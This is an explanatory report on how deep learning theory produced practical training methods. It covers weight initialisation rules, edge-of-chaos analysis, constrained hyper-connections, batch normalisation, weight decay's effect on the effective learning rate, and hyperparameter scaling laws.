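# Deep learning theory that became practical training methods

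## What it means for a theory of learning to become a training method

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits large neural networks to data. Deep learning theory tries to explain mathematically why this works, how quickly it happens and what sort of network results. Engineers found most of their training methods without the theory, by trying things and keeping what worked. In a few cases, though, the mathematics led to a method that engineers use in training, such as a formula for the size of the starting weights or a new way of computing each update. The best-known case is muP, a scaling rule that came from the study of infinitely wide networks and lets engineers tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one.

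### Inside a training run

In the position paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) divide a deep learning system into four parts: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. An engineer can inspect all four and record every number in them, but training is hard to understand because of how they interact.

The architecture is the network itself, a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs are the layer's activations. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Most large networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes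 x + f(x) instead of f(x). This gives signals a direct path around f.

For a language model, the data is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. The loss measures how badly the network does this, averaged over the tokens in the text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

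That leaves the learning rule. The gradient records, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Stochastic gradient descent takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient g on it and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate. The method is "stochastic" because each batch is a sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data. Adam, the usual choice for language models over the past several years, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). It moves the weight by η × m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division by √v, weights whose gradients are always small still change by a reasonable amount at each step. A common variant, AdamW, adds weight decay,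 which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

Someone has to choose η, and a network with one weight w shows why the choice matters. Suppose the loss is ½aw², where a is the curvature. The gradient is aw, so each step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηa). With a small η the weight moves slowly towards zero, where the loss is lowest. With η between 1/a and 2/a it overshoots and changes sign at each step, but still gets closer. Above 2/a every overshoot is larger than the last and training diverges. In a real network the curvature differs between directions and changes during training, so nobody knows the limit in advance.

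Hyperparameters are the settings engineers fix before training. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the announcement of a small open language model, gives a typical set: the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.0002, and batches of 2.36 million tokens in sequences of 4,096. The model has 3 billion parameters (in practice, weights) and, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), it trained on 11 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.7 million updates at that batch size. Other hyperparameters include width, depth, the spread of the random starting weights, the strength of weight decay, and the schedule by which the learning rate rises at the start of the run and falls towards the end.

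### What trial and error costs

The obvious way to choose a learning rate and batch size is to try a grid of values and keep the best. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predictable Scale* on a scale few others could afford, training 3,700 models over nearly a million GPU-hours. They trained 120 of those models from scratch to map how the final loss depends on learning rate and batch size for a single model size (one billion parameters) and dataset size (100 billion tokens). The loss surface is bowl-shaped and fairly flat near the minimum, so a slightly wrong setting raises the loss only a little.

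Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours and cost 490 million dollars. The estimate is rough because it relies on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3. At that price, mapping two hyperparameters with 120 such runs would cost about 59 billion dollars. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

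So engineers experiment on small models and do the large run only once. Hugging Face's team tested its changes to SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens, under one per cent of the full training set. Hugging Face calls machine learning "very much an experimental science" and advises starting from a design that already works and changing only what a test supports. It warns against exhaustive grid searches even at small scale. Even so, the cost of experiments adds up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 500 million went into the final runs behind released models. Better tuning rules could have saved at most the remainder, and probably much less, because it also covers synthetic data and basic research.

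The best settings for a small model are usually not the best for a large one, so results from small experiments often don't carry over directly. Knowing how the settings change with size saves a great deal of money, whether that knowledge comes from a derivation or from a curve fitted to measurements.

### Theory, regularity and recipe

An explanatory theory is a mathematical account of why training behaves as it does, derived from the network and the update rule rather than only fitted to measurements. The limit of 2/a above is a small example because it follows from the loss and the update rule without any experiment.

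An empirical regularity is a pattern that appears reliably in measurements, whether or not anyone can derive it. The most famous examples are scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, the loss falls as a power of network size, amount of data and computation. Engineers rely on these curves to plan runs, yet Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no existing framework can robustly predict the exponents in realistic settings. Sometimes a theory explains part of a regularity. When gradient descent uses all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern called the edge of stability. The one-weight calculation explains the value 2/η, and more elaborate analyses explain why training does not diverge at that point. No theory yet explains the climb quantitatively for realistic networks.

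A recipe is an instruction that an engineer can follow: a formula for a setting, a placement of a layer, an update rule. Li and colleagues turned their measurements into one. With N for the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) and D for the number of training tokens, it reads:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

Under the formula from Li and colleagues, a model ten times larger trained on the same data should have a learning rate about a fifth as high, and ten times more data calls for batches nearly four times larger. On a test case kept out of the fit, the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.09 per cent of the best found by exhaustive search. Li and colleagues call the bowl shape of the loss a "theoretical foundation" for their law, but they measured that shape and did not derive it, so this report treats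 the law as a regularity with no theory behind it.

Recipes of this kind can work well, but when something goes wrong, engineers may not be able to tell why. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, describes such a case for a mixture of experts, a model in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The developers predicted the learning rate and batch size from laws fitted to smaller runs, then also tried a smaller batch. The smaller batch did better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no significant change on the other 48. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences among 59 tests, so the improvement is probably real, if modest. The developers could not tell whether the predicted batch was too large, the predicted learning rate was off, or both.

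The team found one weakness in the fit. Rankings of models by loss on held-out training documents agreed poorly with rankings by benchmark score (42 per cent on the report's agreement measure, against 87 to 94 per cent for other validation texts). Changing the validation text also changed the predicted settings, so the team averaged several predictions. The baseline run also suffered from runaway activations and a sudden jump in the loss, which the team first blamed on a high learning rate. Adding a loss term on the experts' outputs eventually fixed the problem, and the final model trained stably at the predicted rate. A fitted formula describes no mechanism that could help engineers diagnose such a problem, whereas a derivation has assumptions they can check, although those may also fail.

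### A disagreement about usefulness

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that theory is already useful in places, though they acknowledged that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". A reviewer of their paper replied in *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the field has "yielded little practical fruit", with rules for scaling hyperparameters as the notable exception.

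Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Simon and colleagues count scaling laws as useful results, along with hyperparameter transfer, some optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Under the definitions above, scaling laws are regularities that engineers found by measurement, so explanatory theory gets little credit for them.

The reviewer reports, from conversations with deep learning engineers, that these theories have not been useful in practice for large language models. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a blog post from the company where Simon works, states that muP is now used in production-scale training. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, the log of an open model-building project, concludes from the project's own trial that muP is "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". None of this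 is strong evidence, because the reviewer's conversations are private, Imbue has an interest in the answer and names no runs, and Marin is one project. Published accounts of large training runs are better evidence.

Simon and colleagues list less hyperparameter tuning and rigorous foundations for AI safety work as goals of the same theory. This is difficult for people worried about AI risk, because if explaining learning reliably makes systems stronger, nobody can call research safe just because its only goal is understanding.

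### Four questions for each case

If engineers were already using a method when a theory explained it, the method did not come from the theory, though the theory may still help them improve later methods. Simon and colleagues give the example of flight, where inventors built aeroplanes largely by trial and error, and the aerodynamic theory that followed made better aircraft possible.

The lag between a theoretical result and its use in practice has two parts. The first is the time from the result's publication to the first published recipe, and the second is the time from that recipe to its first documented use in a large training run. Companies do not publish everything they do, so the first actual use may have come before the first documented one, and the true lag may be shorter than the measured one.

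The measured gain from a new method depends heavily on the comparison. A new method nearly always beats a badly tuned old one, and the people who run the comparison often invented the new method. Li and colleagues, for instance, report that the losses from earlier published formulas were between 0.4 and just under 1 per cent above the best, against 0.09 per cent for their own. Because loss falls slowly as computing grows, a difference of half a per cent can correspond to a sizeable share of a training budget. The most informative figure is usually how much less computation a method needs to reach the same loss.

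The hardest question to answer is whether experiment alone would have found the same thing. The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review* raises it even against muP, the field's best example, arguing that engineers could derive such rules either empirically or heuristically from simple toy models. A derivation from a toy model is still explanatory theory, so if one suffices, only the more elaborate mathematics was unnecessary. The empirical route is the stronger objection. Li and colleagues put the cost of their million GPU-hours at upwards of a million dollars, a small fraction of one per cent of the estimated cost of Grok 4, so a large laboratory can easily afford to find a tuning rule by brute force. Where theory did find a rule first, its contribution may be that the rule arrived earlier, cost less to find, or held in a range where nobody had yet run the experiments.

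## Initial weights: keeping signals the same size through many layers

Every weight in a network needs a value before training starts. Engineers draw these values at random, because units with identical starting weights would get identical gradients and never learn to do different things. They also have to decide how widely to spread the values. If the weights are too small, the signal shrinks at each layer, and if they are too large, it grows. Over many layers, either effect compounds until the network can't learn. A few lines of algebra give the spread that keeps the signal about the same size from layer to layer.

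### The variance rule

For a unit with n inputs, the weighted sum that goes into the nonlinear function is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero and variance Var(w). Each term then has mean zero and variance Var(w) × E[x²], where E[x²] is the average squared input. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(y) = n × Var(w) × E[x²]

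Some nonlinear functions barely change small values. For example, tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and near zero its output almost equals its input. When the signals are small, each layer multiplies the mean squared signal by n × Var(w), so the signal keeps its size if Var(w) = 1/n.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, derived this condition along with a second one for gradients. Gradients travel backwards through the same weights, so the relevant count is the number of units a layer feeds (n_out) and not the number that feed it (n_in). Unless the two counts are equal, no single variance satisfies both conditions. Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

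Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

The common heuristic at the time gave a variance of only 1/(3n). In tanh networks, Glorot and Bengio found that an average layer scaled a small change in its input by about 0.5 under the old heuristic and 0.8 under their rule. They also noted that the calculation holds only at initialization. Once training begins, the weights depend on the data and the independence assumption fails.

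The derivation also fails for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the correction. Because y is as likely to be negative as positive, ReLU wipes out half of its mean square on average. The signal that reaches the next layer is therefore

E[x²] after = ½ × n × Var(w) × E[x²] before

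and it keeps its size only if Var(w) = 2/n. The same factor of two appears in the backward direction, since ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative.

The factor of two matters in deep networks because its effect compounds with each layer. In a network of 30 ReLU layers of equal width n, the Glorot and Bengio compromise gives a weight variance of 1/n, so each layer halves the mean squared signal. After 30 layers, the mean square is (1/2)³⁰ of its original value, or about one part in a billion. With a variance of 2/n, each layer keeps the mean square the same.

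He and colleagues compared the two rules on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. A 22-layer network learned under both rules, though its error started falling sooner with 2/n. A 30-layer network learned with 2/n, but under the older rule its gradients vanished and it stalled completely, even with more training. When both rules worked, the choice between them had almost no effect on final accuracy. In a 14-layer network, for example, the error rates were 33.8 and 33.9 per cent.

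The formula made a 30-layer network trainable, but its error was 38.6 per cent, worse than that of the 14-layer network. At the time, simply adding layers did not improve results. The formula's immediate benefit was to save work. The VGG team, whose networks were among the best of 2014, had struggled to train their deeper models from scratch, so they first trained a shallower model to supply starting weights. Engineers commonly set the initial weights in every layer to the same standard deviation, 0.01. He and colleagues calculated that the right values for one VGG model ranged from 0.021 to 0.059, and that using 0.01 throughout would shrink gradients about 17,000-fold between the tenth convolutional layer and the second. With the formula, they could train a 19-layer network directly. Its top-5 error (the share of images for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses)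 was 6.5 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for VGG's best single model. He and colleagues mainly credited direct training for the improvement, but they had also changed the architecture and did not isolate the cause.

Both papers contain the derivation and the formula together, so there was no delay between theory and method. By 2014 the software library Caffe offered Glorot and Bengio's rule under the name "Xavier", after Glorot's first name. Trial and error might well have found the missing factor of two, since it is a single number. The VGG example suggests that the dependence on layer size was harder to spot, because good engineers had used one constant for every layer and found a laborious way around the consequences.

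### Order, chaos and trainable depth

A network can keep its signals the same size and still lose the information in them. If it turns every photograph into nearly the same activations, later layers can't tell a cat from a lorry. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues therefore studied whether two inputs become more or less alike as they pass through a random network (*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, 2016).

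They used mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the many interacting parts of a system with their average effect. In a very wide layer, each unit's input is a sum of many nearly independent terms, so it follows a bell curve. A few numbers then describe the whole layer. Write the weight variance as σ²/n, so that σ² is 1 under Glorot and Bengio's rule (for equal widths) and 2 under He and colleagues'. With tanh units, the size of a single signal settles to a fixed value within about four layers. The similarity between two signals changes more slowly, over about 20 layers, and its fate depends on

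χ = σ² × E[φ′(y)²]

where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function and the average runs over the bell curve of inputs y. This χ is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs.

When χ is below 1, nearby inputs merge as they pass through the layers, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. When χ is above 1, nearby inputs drift apart and the network is chaotic. The boundary at χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos. Poole and colleagues focused mainly on chaotic networks, which can compute functions whose complexity grows exponentially with depth even when their weights are random.

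Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a prediction about training. They showed that the variance of the gradient is also multiplied by χ at every layer on the way back, so gradients vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a characteristic depth of

ξ = −1 / ln χ

At χ = 0.95, ξ is about 19 layers, at χ = 0.99 it is about 100, and at χ = 1 it is infinite. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two small image datasets with many different starting variances. The networks trained when their depth was below roughly 6ξ, whichever dataset or optimiser they used. At χ = 0.95, that limit is about 117 layers. The theory gives ξ, but the factor of 6 came from the experiments, and Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain it.

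They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, removes the edge of chaos, because two copies of the same input pass through different sets of units and come out different. Switching off 1 per cent of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

For ReLU, the slope is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so χ = σ²/2. He and colleagues' rule sets σ² = 2, which makes χ = 1 and puts a ReLU network at the edge of chaos. Schoenholz and colleagues did not claim that their theory covers ReLU, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit and the signal's size may not settle. Their formula also assumes infinitely wide layers. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) puts the edge for finite-width networks at a somewhat larger weight variance, and the difference shrinks as the layers get wider.

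### Ten thousand plain layers

In theory, networks at the edge of chaos can be trained at any depth. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers. Convolutional networks process images by sliding small grids of weights (kernels) across them. The trained networks had no residual connections and no normalisation layers (which rescale activations to a standard size).

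Setting χ to 1 fixes the average stretch, but a layer can still stretch some directions and shrink others, and over thousands of layers the differences become very large. Xiao and colleagues wanted vectors in every direction to keep their length, a condition called dynamical isometry. They used random orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and kept the signals small so that tanh stayed close to a straight line. In a 4,000-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, ordinary random weights at the critical variance gave less than 60 per cent accuracy after about 60 passes through the data. Orthogonal weights exceeded 60 per cent after one pass and reached 95 per cent after about seven.

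In image networks, each kernel also mixes neighbouring positions, so after thousands of layers only the most uniform patterns remain. Very deep networks with orthogonal kernels fitted their training images perfectly but did badly on new ones. Xiao and colleagues fixed this by putting all of a kernel's starting weight at its centre, so that at first each position passes on only its own signal. With this change, 10,000-layer networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A 2,048-layer network without the change reached about 70 per cent on CIFAR-10.

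Engineers had little reason to copy the method, because residual connections and batch normalisation, which both appeared in 2015 before this mean-field work, already let people train networks with hundreds of layers. But the experiment could show whether those techniques only make deep networks trainable or also make them better. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers, and concluded that residual connections and normalisation probably improve the model itself. Their best CIFAR-10 result, 89.9 per cent, came from a network of just 50 layers, though the comparison with 10,000 layers isn't quite fair because they shrank the images in the deeper networks to save computation. The near-linearity that carries signals through 10,000 layers may be part of the reason accuracy stopped improving, since a stack of purely linear layers can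 do no more than a single one.

*mHC-lite* (2026) describes residual connections as essential to scaling language models such as GPT-3 and Llama. The mean-field work was good science, but it addressed a problem that engineers had already solved by other means. However, the study of signals in wide random networks later contributed to muP.

### Mixing residual streams without amplifying them

With residual connections, the output of a deep stack of layers is the original input plus everything the layers have added. The original input is not scaled in this sum, however many layers there are.

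In 2024 Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which replace this single running signal with several parallel ones, called streams. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its result back to them. Between layers, a small learned matrix H mixes the streams:

new streams = H × old streams + the layer's output, shared among the streams

The extra arithmetic is negligible when there are only four streams, and most of the benefit comes from H. In a test reported in DeepSeek's paper *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), learning H alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and also learning how to read and write the streams brought the total reduction to 0.027.

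But the original signal is no longer guaranteed to arrive unchanged, as it is with an ordinary residual connection. It is now multiplied by the product of all the mixing matrices, and nothing keeps that product close to one. A signal that grew by 10 per cent per layer would be 3,000 times as large after 84 layers. Xie and colleagues measured the worst-case amplification in a model with 27 billion parameters and found peaks of about 3,000. The loss in that run jumped unexpectedly at around step 12,000, when the gradients also became unstable.

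They solved this by allowing only doubly stochastic matrices, which have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to one. With two streams, such a matrix might have rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Stream values of 10 and 2 would become 7.6 and 4.4. Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the total stays at 12. The spectral norm of such a matrix (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) is never more than one. The product of any number of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the bound holds at any depth. With a single stream, the matrix can only be the number 1, which gives the ordinary residual connection.

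Training does not produce such matrices by itself. Xie and colleagues take the exponential of each learned entry to make it positive, then alternately rescale the columns and rows to make each sum to one, a procedure Sinkhorn and Knopp published in 1967. Xie's group stops after 20 rounds, so the sums are not exact. The measured amplification across the whole network peaked at about 1.6 instead of 1, and training ran smoothly.

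Xie and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model in three versions, with these benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | Constrained (mHC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
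| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Hyper-connections, which owe little to signal propagation theory, raised the average score by 3.6 points, and the constraint added only 0.9 more. The unconstrained run also recovered well enough from its jump in loss to beat the ordinary model on every test. The main argument for the constraint is therefore that it reduces risk, because amplification that did not ruin a 27-billion-parameter run could ruin a much larger and more expensive one. That seems plausible, but the published results stop at 27 billion parameters, and Xie and colleagues only mention that in-house experiments on larger models support their conclusion.

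The theory was more useful for diagnosing problems. Yandex's developers had first blamed the learning rate for their runaway activations, whereas Xie and colleagues knew from the equations which product of matrices to examine, and they found that it was exploding.

The constrained version finished with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and its advantage shrank only slightly between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters. With four streams, it took 6.7 per cent longer to train, and keeping the increase that small required a lot of engineering. Without optimisation, four streams require moving about eleven times as many numbers to and from memory as an ordinary residual connection does. Training an ordinary model for that extra time would close some of the gap.

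Other researchers have tried to improve on the constraint. *KromHC* (2026) objects that the 20 rounds of rescaling do not guarantee exact sums and need custom GPU code. *mHC-lite* makes the sums exact by building H as a weighted average of permutation matrices, but the number of permutations rises from 24 with four streams to 40,320 with eight. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) reports that an exact projection gives slightly better image classification than 30 rounds of rescaling. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) accepts that doubly stochastic matrices restore stability but argues that the constraint itself limits what the network can express.

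DeepSeek used manifold-constrained hyper-connections, with the same doubly stochastic constraint, throughout its next generation of models, the V4 series, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This flagship series was public by May 2026, less than six months after the method was published in December 2025. DeepSeek also wrote the paper on the method, so development of the two probably overlapped.

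## Normalisation: a method that worked before anyone could explain it

Normalisation layers keep signals at a steady size by rescaling the activations throughout training. Formulas for starting weights can't do this once training changes the weights. Two Google researchers introduced batch normalisation, the first kind to become widespread, in 2015. It worked very well, but their explanation of why it worked was probably wrong.

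### What batch normalisation computes

The method of Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, treats each unit separately. Take the values x that one unit produces for the examples in a batch, and let μ be their mean and σ² their variance. The layer computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

where ε prevents division by zero, as it does in Adam. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can choose a different mean and spread or even restore the original values.

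The gradient must account for how μ and σ depend on the weights. Otherwise the optimiser may keep increasing a constant that the layer then subtracts, so the constant grows without limit while the loss stays the same. Ioffe and Szegedy's first attempts computed the statistics outside the gradient step, and training diverged.

During training, the output for one photograph depends on which other photographs are in the batch. After training, the layer uses fixed averages from the training data, so the same photograph always gives the same output.

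Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalisation to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which change during training, so it has to keep adapting. They argued that training would go faster if the mean and variance of each layer's inputs stayed fixed. In a small network trained on MNIST, they showed that the inputs to a typical unit drifted much less with batch normalisation.

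Their main test used a version of Inception, Google's image classifier, on ImageNet:

| Version | Learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Same, with a higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

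The paper's headline figure is 14 times fewer training steps, but batch normalisation alone cut the number by a factor of 2.3. The rest of the reduction came with a higher learning rate, weaker weight decay, no dropout and several smaller changes. Batch normalisation contributed to that part too, because without it, at a learning rate of 0.0075, the network's weights grew beyond what the computer could represent.

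Other researchers soon took the explanation for granted. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) describes internal covariate shift as an important problem that Ioffe and Szegedy had identified, and offers another way to reduce it that needs no batch statistics.

### Adding the shift back

If batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs stable, then making them unstable again should undo the benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this with a VGG network on CIFAR-10 in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise to every activation after each batch normalisation layer. They drew the noise from a new distribution at every step, with a non-zero mean and a changing spread, so the statistics of later layers' inputs kept changing.

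The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalised one, and much better than a network without normalisation, even though its activations were less stable than those of either. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

The mean and variance may be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when they updated all the layers before it. By this measure, batch normalisation often increased the shift. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, the gradients before and after the update were nearly identical without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it. The batch-normalised network still learned much better, which is good evidence against the original explanation, at least for these networks.

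Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. When the loss is smooth, the gradient at the current weights is still a good guide after a large step, so a higher learning rate is safe. They found that gradients were up to nearly a hundred times more predictable along the gradient direction in the batch-normalised VGG network, especially early in training.

They also proved a bound for one batch normalisation layer. If g is the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs in the unnormalised network, and ĝ is the same gradient after adding the layer, then

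‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − a − b)

where a and b are never negative. The term a measures how far g points towards moving every value in the batch by the same amount, and b measures how far it points towards stretching them all together. Normalisation cancels both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss.

The bound covers a single added layer at one moment in training, with γ and β held constant. It guarantees a smaller gradient only when γ is no larger than σ, though Santurkar and colleagues found that σ is usually large in practice. They also left out residual networks, because residual connections seemed to bring some of the same benefits and would have confused the comparison. But by 2018, residual networks were among the most important architectures that used batch normalisation.

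The smoothness explanation didn't lead directly to a better layer. Santurkar and colleagues tried dividing by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value or the largest value, and got comparable results. Engineers could therefore use any of these measures, but they had little reason to switch.

### Why the size of the weights stops mattering

A simpler property of normalisation turned out to be more useful. Multiply all the weights into a unit by a positive constant c. Every value the unit produces is now c times as large, and so are the batch's mean and standard deviation. The factor cancels (ignoring ε), so the output is unchanged and so is the loss:

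L(cw) = L(w)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to w. The chain rule puts a factor of c on the left:

c × ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w) / c

Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient. Since the weights are also twice as long, a step at the same learning rate changes their direction only a quarter as much. Only the direction affects the output, so the learning rate that matters is

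effective learning rate = η / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Ioffe and Szegedy had already derived the rule for gradients in 2015 and noted that it would restrain the growth of the weights. The consequence for weight decay came from van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*.

Engineers normally use weight decay to keep a network simple, on the theory that smaller weights give a less complicated function. With normalisation, scaling down the weights doesn't change the function, but weight decay still affects training because it shrinks the weight norm ‖w‖, which raises the effective learning rate.

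The lengths settle where two opposing effects balance. Moving a weight vector along its own direction leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras, each step of plain gradient descent then adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length. Weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Since the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, write ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖. Setting the two changes equal gives

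‖w‖⁴ = ηG² / (2λ)

effective learning rate = √(2ηλ) / G

In the long run, only the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ matters, so an engineer who makes weight decay ten times stronger should make the learning rate ten times smaller. (One formula in the paper has η/λ under the square root, which looks like a slip because the other steps give the product.) In experiments on CIFAR-10, van Laarhoven found the predicted relation for gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. For Adam, both theory and experiment gave a weaker relation, with the best learning rate proportional to 1/√λ.

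*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that in a 32-layer residual network trained without weight decay, the growing weights cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. With weight decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant until η itself was lowered. The paper concludes that in batch-normalised networks, keeping the effective rate from falling explains nearly all of weight decay's benefit on new data.

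*An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (Li and Arora, 2019) gives an exact version of the result. If weight decay multiplies the weights by ρ = 1 − ηλ at each step, then removing it and instead multiplying the learning rate by 1/ρ² at each step gives a network with the same outputs throughout training. The formula is a little more complicated with momentum. For one standard residual network, it replaces weight decay with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and grows by 48 per cent on every pass through the data. After 50 passes, the rate would be more than 300 million times its starting value and the weights would also have grown enormously, but the outputs would be the same as with weight decay.

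Nobody had much reason to train this way, since the result is the same. The equivalence is more useful for understanding which settings are redundant. For example, it explains why normalised networks with weight decay are not very sensitive to the size of their starting weights. Changing that size has the same effect as changing the initial learning rate, and the exponential growth soon makes the difference negligible. Normalisation therefore made the formulas for initial weights less important, even though they had a much better derivation than normalisation did.

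The equivalence also provides a test for other theories. *Position* (2025), a paper on formulas meant to predict how well a network will do on new data, extends it to make the weights arbitrarily large without changing the network's function. A formula that depends on weight size then gives the rescaled network a much worse score, even though it behaves identically to the original.

Van Laarhoven suggested rescaling each weight vector to length 1 after every step. This fixes the effective learning rate at η and makes weight decay almost irrelevant unless it is very strong. In his experiments, the results barely depended on λ, which left one less setting to tune. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025) belongs to a separate debate about how much weight decay matters when engineers carry a learning rate from a small model to a large one.

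### Taking the layer out

Residual networks can be trained with a thousand layers if they use batch normalisation, but often fail at a hundred without it. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) explains this using only the variance rule.

Each block computes x + f(x). With He and colleagues' starting weights and no normalisation, f(x) has the same variance as x, so every block doubles the variance. After 100 blocks, the variance is about 10³⁰ times its original value. With batch normalisation inside f, the variance of f(x) is about 1 however large x is, so each block adds only 1 to the variance. The input to block ℓ then has variance ℓ, and the block contributes 1/(ℓ + 1) of its output's variance, which is about 1 per cent for the hundredth block. At the start of training, a deep block therefore passes its input on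 almost unchanged, so signals and gradients get through easily.

If this is why deep residual networks train, a small multiplier should be able to replace the normalisation layer. De and Smith put a learned multiplier at the end of each f and set it to zero at the start of training. They called this method SkipInit, and it takes about one line of code. On CIFAR-10, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.3 per cent accuracy with SkipInit and 94.6 per cent with batch normalisation. When the multiplier started at 1 instead of 0, even a 100-layer network failed to train.

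They also tried dividing x + f(x) by √2 after each block, which keeps the variance constant but leaves x and f(x) equally important. A 100-layer network then reached only 88.9 per cent, and a 1,000-layer network did not train. Keeping the variance constant was therefore not enough to train these networks well.

The results also limit how much smoothness can explain. De and Smith agreed that batch normalisation allows higher learning rates, but found that this helps only with large batches. With small batches, the best learning rate was about the same with or without normalisation, and far below the rate at which training becomes unstable. Normalised networks still did better with small batches, so smoothness can't have been the main reason in that case. On ImageNet, SkipInit almost matched batch normalisation's accuracy with batches of 256 (74.9 per cent against 75.0) but fell well behind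 with batches of 4,096 (70.8 against 74.9). Both explanations can be right if they describe different benefits.

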